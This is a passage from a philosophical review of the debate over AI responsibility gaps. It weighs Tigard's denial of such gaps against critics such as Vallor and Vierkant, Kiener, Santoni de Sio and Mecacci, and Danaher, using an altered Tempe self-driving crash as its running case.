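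In the other case, the patient uploads the results and an automated system returns the diagnosis. A medical professional occasionally checks samples of its output but never meets patients, and works in a team with software engineers and data scientists. The patient doesn't know whom to confront, and it isn't clear that anyone on the team would think it was their duty to respond, or that any one of them *should*. The clinician's error was as hard to explain as the system's, so Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the important difference is the relationship with the patient.

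To confirm this, they imagine that the medical professional also invented and built the system and was the only person to deploy it. She still can't explain the error, but now she is clearly the one who must answer to the patient. This seems right, but it may not quite show what they want, because she also decided alone to put the system into use, which gave her a kind of control that no member of the team had. A cleaner test would be a hospital director who approves the system alone and never meets a patient. Many people would probably say that the director must answer for the error as well, which suggests that control over deployment, which Himmelreich emphasised, is part of what makes someone answerable.

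Putting a person in front of the victim is not enough either. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who faces stranded passengers but can do little except point them to an app. The passengers know they can't fairly be angry with the agent, and the agent's embarrassment wouldn't improve anything. Something similar could happen in the altered Tempe crash. Vasquez, who was in the car, would face the family's anger but can't change the software, while the engineers who can change it might never meet the family.

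Tigard's best reply is that this gap is not specific to technology. Vallor and Vierkant say that it is hardly unique to AI, that large corporations produce it too, and that the solutions probably lie in the same direction. A hospital could give each patient a named doctor with the authority to suspend the system and the duty to explain its mistakes. Vallor and Vierkant would answer that AI is making an old problem worse by breaking up tasks that one person used to carry out from start to finish. They offer no solution, and they doubt that encouraging companies to develop better collective characters would be enough. Several companies usually share in one system, and an apologetic employee may have the power only to apologise.

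That objection doesn't refute Tigard's claim that there is no techno-responsibility gap, but it weakens his optimism. He relied on someone like the engineer coming forward to take responsibility. If Vallor and Vierkant are right, organisations that use AI tend to be arranged so that nobody has a clear reason to do this.

### Correcting a machine or repairing it

Tigard also thought that people could hold machines accountable by correcting them, but he left it unclear how this differs from recalibrating a thermostat. Strawson's distinction between excuses and exemptions gives Tollon a reason to think that it doesn't differ much. A passenger who spills coffee on his neighbour because of turbulence has an excuse. She has no reason to resent him for the spill, but he is still the kind of agent she could resent, and she would have good reason to if he poured it on her on purpose. A small child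 is exempt because the child is not yet that kind of agent. Adults take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward someone who is exempt, which means they manage that person's behaviour without supposing that the person deserves praise or blame.

Tollon argues that this attitude is appropriate toward AI in all three senses of responsibility. Current systems care about nothing and make no judgements that they could defend. They also can't weigh anyone's interests or take the perspective of a person they have harmed, so they can't show the lack of regard that makes resentment appropriate. Someone whose phone crashes during a sale may be annoyed at missing a pair of shoes, but taking revenge on the phone would be absurd.

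The difference between an excuse and an exemption also matters to victims. Tollon borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but people expect him to feel terrible and perhaps to try to console the parents. If the lorry drives itself, there is no driver from whom to expect this. Tollon therefore agrees with Tigard that AI creates no gap in the strict sense, but accepts that people may still be dissatisfied when their anger has no fitting target.

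Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, takes nearly the opposite view of machines. Like Tigard, Gogoshin starts from the ways people actually hold one another responsible, and concludes that these practices demand much less than philosophers suppose. People can't see one another's motives, so they praise a man for helping a stranger even if he only wanted to impress the bystanders. When someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match, the friend's resentment is an unpleasant consequence that makes him less likely to do it again, but it isn't what made his action wrong. For Gogoshin, holding people responsible in this way is a form of conditioning, and it requires them to behave reliably according to moral norms.

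If so, a robot that could reliably do the same would also be morally responsible. It would not need to feel hurt when blamed, because its designers could produce the same behaviour in other ways, including reinforcement learning that responds to people's disapproval. Gogoshin leaves others to determine whether engineers can build such a robot.

It seems odd to call something responsible if nobody would see any point in blaming it. Gogoshin replies that being responsible differs from being an appropriate target of active blame, but concedes that a robot can't feel guilt or receive forgiveness, so blaming it would create a "blame vacuum". Some people can't give their victims what they want either, for instance because of addiction or mental illness, and Gogoshin proposes institutions that would stand in for both these people and robots. The proposal is humane, but it means that the robot's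 responsibility doesn't give victims what they were missing.

Vallor and Vierkant reject the view because they think responsibility practices aim to produce better *agents*, not merely better behaviour. Engineers could one day steer an asteroid away from Earth, but that wouldn't make the asteroid responsible. A machine's conduct improves because its designers, users or regulators have understood a moral reason. The promise-breaker is at least capable of understanding one himself, and his friend usually hopes that he will, though Gogoshin can fairly say that nobody can check whether he has. A guide dog follows the norms of its role very reliably, but few people would call it morally responsible.

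So correcting a machine looks much more like repair, at least for the systems these philosophers have in mind. Most of what survives of Tigard's positive argument concerns how people can explain, apologise and put things right without having been to blame. In a later paper, *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) assumes that AI systems can't be responsible in the traditional sense and accepts that gaps arise. But Gogoshin denies that these gaps are unique to AI, and considers the human system of praise and blame too flawed to be worth saving from them.

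## Whether a gap remains, and whether it would be bad

The main objection to Tigard's dilemma is that a responsibility gap is exactly a legitimate demand without a fitting target, so showing that there is no target doesn't remove the gap. When a company goes bankrupt owing its staff a month's pay, the staff still have a claim, even though there may be nobody left who can pay them.

Tigard could answer that the company hired these people and promised to pay them, so someone owed the debt when it arose. In the altered Tempe crash, perhaps no one ever owed the family what they are demanding. The objection therefore works only if something other than having a target makes the family's demand legitimate. Kiener similarly argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent.

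### What could make the demand legitimate

*Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can attribute to people and how much robust intuitions call for. Gaps are easy to find on this definition, but intuitions can be wrong. Oimann and Tollon describe an exchange in which Danaher argued in 2016 that people are innate retributivists, so machines would leave them wanting to punish but with no appropriate target. Steven Kraaijeveld replied that these intuitions can't justify retributive blame. If he is right, a gap that consists only of unmet intuitions is a psychological problem, and Tigard can admit that it exists.

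Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, discuss an argument by David Copp about organisations. Copp imagines an organisation that has done wrong although every member has an excuse or a justification. He finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, and concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. Tigard reasons in the opposite direction, taking the lack of anyone to blame as evidence against the demand to blame someone. It isn't obvious which direction is right. In the altered Tempe case, Copp's reasoning might imply that Uber as a company is to blame, but only if the company did something wrong that its employees individually did not.

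Another reason to doubt Tigard's inference doesn't depend on Copp. Suppose a company divides the work on a product so finely that no one ever has enough control to be blameworthy. If having no one to blame made the victims' demand unfounded, the company would have removed their grounds for complaint by reorganising. Tigard can say that managers who divided the work to avoid blame are themselves to blame. But companies often end up with such structures because they want to save money, and the victims' complaint doesn't seem any weaker when they do.

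### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow were mostly worried about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is only one of four problems:

- A culpability gap arises when people contribute to an avoidable harm, such as a crash, but each has a legitimate excuse.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their conduct to one another. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient why an AI system produced the diagnosis she relied on.
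- A public accountability gap arises when officials can't explain and justify their decisions to the citizens entitled to question them. Virginia Eubanks has described private contractors in some US states who could not or would not explain failures in the software that allocated welfare benefits.
- An active responsibility gap arises when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not her job.

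What they call moral accountability is close to Shoemaker's answerability, and is not the kind of accountability that involves sanctions.

Tigard's dilemma applies most directly to the culpability gap. An active responsibility gap can exist before anyone is harmed, so an argument about whom to blame afterwards can't remove it. The doctor's patient is right to demand an explanation from her, but she can't give one. Tigard might reply that these are ordinary failures by people with duties, so they belong on the side of his dilemma where responsibility traces back to a human. This is plausible for the manager. But the doctor may have chosen a reliable system and used it properly, and she would then owe an explanation she can't give even though she hasn't failed at anything.

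Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally tolerable, which puts them closer to Tigard than one might expect. They still think such gaps have bad effects. People who can regularly escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, and victims may find it harder to get compensation or may turn on a scapegoat.

Among those who dismiss the problem, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mainly criticize Simpson and Müller, who compared AI failures to the collapse of a properly built bridge. They object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care requires for systems like these. Engineers may honestly believe they did enough when the public, on good grounds, disagrees. For much the same reason, courts no longer rely only on professional opinion in medical negligence cases. The objection matters for Tigard too, because whether a crash traces back to a human often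 depends on whether someone was careless. In the actual Tempe case, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would provisionally extend some blame to Uber, for testing features that were not yet safe on a public road, and to the Arizona authorities, for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies.

One proposal is that organisations design systems for "meaningful human control". This includes a condition called tracing, which requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and can't do, knows that others may legitimately hold them responsible for the action, and is able to fulfil that role. The organisation thus ensures in advance that there is someone who can fittingly be held responsible. Tigard could support this as a safety measure, since people who expect to answer for a system will probably take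 more care with it. But if it is also worth doing for the victims' sake, then victims lack something when it isn't done.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has stalled because the participants begin from different theories of responsibility and rarely say so. Some start from facts about the agent, and others from people's practices of holding one another responsible. The same division is behind Tigard's dispute with Champagne.

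Oimann and Tollon place Sparrow and Heather Roff, another critic of autonomous weapons, among those who start from facts about the agent and believe in gaps. Danaher, Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich also start from facts about the agent but are sceptical of gaps. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from practices and deny there is a gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes in one.

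This placement suits Tigard's positive argument better than his dilemma, which depends on blame being unfitting regardless of what people feel. Someone who starts from practices can still say that blame is sometimes unfitting. Toddlers, for instance, would not become blameworthy if everybody began to blame them. But Tigard then has to explain why blaming them is unfitting, and he can't treat their lack of control as the basic fact that settles it.

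The same difficulty arises with robots. A growing number of psychological studies have found that people attribute moral responsibility to nonhuman agents and may be willing to blame robots. Sparrow can call this a mistake, because robots lack the necessary capacities. Oimann and Tollon argue that the findings most threaten people like Tigard, who would have to take seriously the question of whether we should blame robots. They acknowledge that he has taken it more seriously than most. He could also reply, using a distinction they mention, that blaming a robot may be rational without being fitting, like a swimmer's fear of a piece of wood that looks like a snake. But the more his reply relies on fittingness, the smaller the role it leaves for the practices.

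The position that nobody holds is also less strange than it sounds, because the same practices might require some person to answer for a death while excusing everyone involved. There would then be a gap within the practices. Vallor and Vierkant come close to this view when they describe the vulnerability gap. Tigard could respond that flexible practices will adapt until the conflict disappears, but that would be a prediction about how a gap might close.

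### Too many responsible people

Kiener agrees with Tigard that there is no gap, but for nearly the opposite reason. He argues that when AI does harm, many people are responsible. On this account, someone is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't require fault. Williams's blameless lorry driver meets both conditions, because everyone who drives has to guard against hitting people. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the death doesn't reflect the driver's judgment.

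The argument for strict answerability starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. If you can't take your children to the beach today, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver can't undo the death, but he can acknowledge his part in it, explain what happened and assure the parents that he took care. Telling them it was bad luck and nothing to do with him would add an insult to the harm. Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but doesn't claim that the argument is conclusive. Someone could accept that the driver owes all this and attribute it to decency instead of responsibility.

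In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because a person's answerability does not shrink when others share it. Carol would not be answerable if she had designed only a backup system that would have failed but never came into operation. Once we add the testers, regulators, interface designers and executives, there is an abundance of responsible people. The problem is then practical, since it isn't feasible to hold all of them answerable and it would be arbitrary to pick out a few.

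On Kiener's view, the engineer and many of her colleagues already owe Herzberg's family an answer. This is better for the family than Tigard's view, on which the engineer might come forward to take responsibility. But the family could still end up like Vallor and Vierkant's patient, who has no idea which member of the team to confront.

An earlier paper, Kiener's *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), assumed for the sake of argument that gaps exist, and suggested that certain people could make themselves answerable by declaring it, much as people give permission by consenting. They could do this even after the harm. Kiener rejected Champagne and Tonkens's version, in which commanders accept blame and punishment in advance. If strict answerability exists, a volunteer who contributed to the harm was already answerable, and her declaration lets others single her out without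 injustice. This would answer the objection that saying "I am responsible" doesn't make it true. The two papers complement each other here, but they offer less help when nobody volunteers, and a company's lawyers may well advise its staff not to.

Some will object that this still leaves a gap in blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harms they contributed to, it would be unclear why anyone also needed blame, unless the answers revealed that someone was at fault. This reply seems persuasive if blame is meant to encourage care and maintain trust. It will not persuade anyone who thinks wrongdoers should suffer, but in the altered crash there may be no wrongdoer.

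Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones. One is an epistemic responsibility gap, a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, which investigators need better evidence to resolve. The other is a control misalignment, a problem with how control is distributed, which designers need to fix by changing who or what controls the system.

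Veluwenkamp and Hindriks had already argued that there are no gaps of the traditional kind, because some harms are accidents and for others someone is indirectly to blame, as a drunk person may be for something he could have prevented while sober. *The risks of autonomous machines* lists designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators as people who might be indirectly to blame. This is very like Tigard's dilemma, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that a machine can have causal control over what happens without the moral control it should possess or at least imitate. They call this a control gap and argue that there is a duty to close it because it exposes people to unacceptable risks. In the altered Tempe case, the car could steer and brake among pedestrians without reliably recognising them, and engineers could have worked on that problem before anyone died.

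The narrower concepts are probably more useful to engineers and regulators than the old one, but they leave out cases where everyone knows that nobody is to blame, the right people have control, and the victims still think someone must answer for the harm. Tigard would be happy to leave these cases out, but his critics could fairly say that they were arguing about exactly these cases.

### Gaps that might be welcome

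Even if responsibility gaps exist, they may not all be bad. Danaher argues that some are worth having because they spare people the burden of tragic choices. A choice is tragic in this sense if it involves a moral conflict that no decision can fully resolve. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may have good reasons to save the younger one, but those reasons don't cancel her duty to the older one.

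Danaher follows Bernard Williams in comparing moral conflicts to conflicts between desires, because in both something is left over whichever way a person decides. If you choose a holiday in Aruba over a fellowship in New York, you may go on wishing you had gone to New York. Conflicts between beliefs are different. If you think you got married on a Friday and then learn that the date was a Saturday, nothing of the old belief remains.

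People facing a tragic choice sometimes cope by pretending there is no conflict. If they take responsibility instead, they may suffer guilt and unfair blame. They can also delegate the choice, but if they delegate it to other people, those people bear the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that everyone else doesn't have to. A machine could make tragic choices without distress, at least with present technology. But people get the full benefit only if nobody traces responsibility back to whoever delegated the choice, so they have to accept a responsibility gap. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that too much delegation could weaken people's moral abilities. The argument wouldn't cover the Tempe crash, because mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle is not a tragic choice.

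Di Nucci objects that people can't lose responsibility by delegating. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice is tragic, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field. But farmers who dislike the division can ask the arbitrator for reasons, and a machine may be unable to give any. Danaher suggests that an opaque system is sometimes preferable, because making the trade-offs explicit could bring back the burden of the choice. That opacity is bad for patients whose treatment loses its funding. They might be entitled to an explanation even if they agree that nobody is to blame, especially from a public hospital.

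Danaher also replies that it is often unfair to expect anyone to bear responsibility for a tragic choice. This is plausible, but it brings him close to Tigard's view that there is no gap. If nobody ought to be responsible, it is hard to see what is missing when nobody is, and the benefit Danaher describes looks more like relief from an unreasonable demand.

Another worry is that companies will use machines to hide their own part in a harm, which Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. Their example is Facebook, which appealed to the complexity of its algorithms after its system enabled antisemitic advertising. Danaher wants open discussion of whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it to a machine, and suggests social insurance funds to compensate people for serious, unexpected harms.

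### What liability law leaves open

An insurance fund and strict liability, which Johnson cited as a precedent, are two ways to pay victims without finding anyone at fault. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), so a developer might be liable for something its engineers didn't foresee.

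Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating liability as a complete solution. Rich companies may just absorb the cost, and reckless conduct that harms nobody incurs no liability. More basically, deciding who pays doesn't settle who is responsible. Kiener notes that evidence of due care makes no difference under strict liability, whereas someone who is strictly answerable can use it to show that she doesn't deserve blame. So Sparrow, Tigard and Kiener could all support a court order for Uber to compensate the family in the altered crash, and still disagree about what, besides money, anyone owed them.
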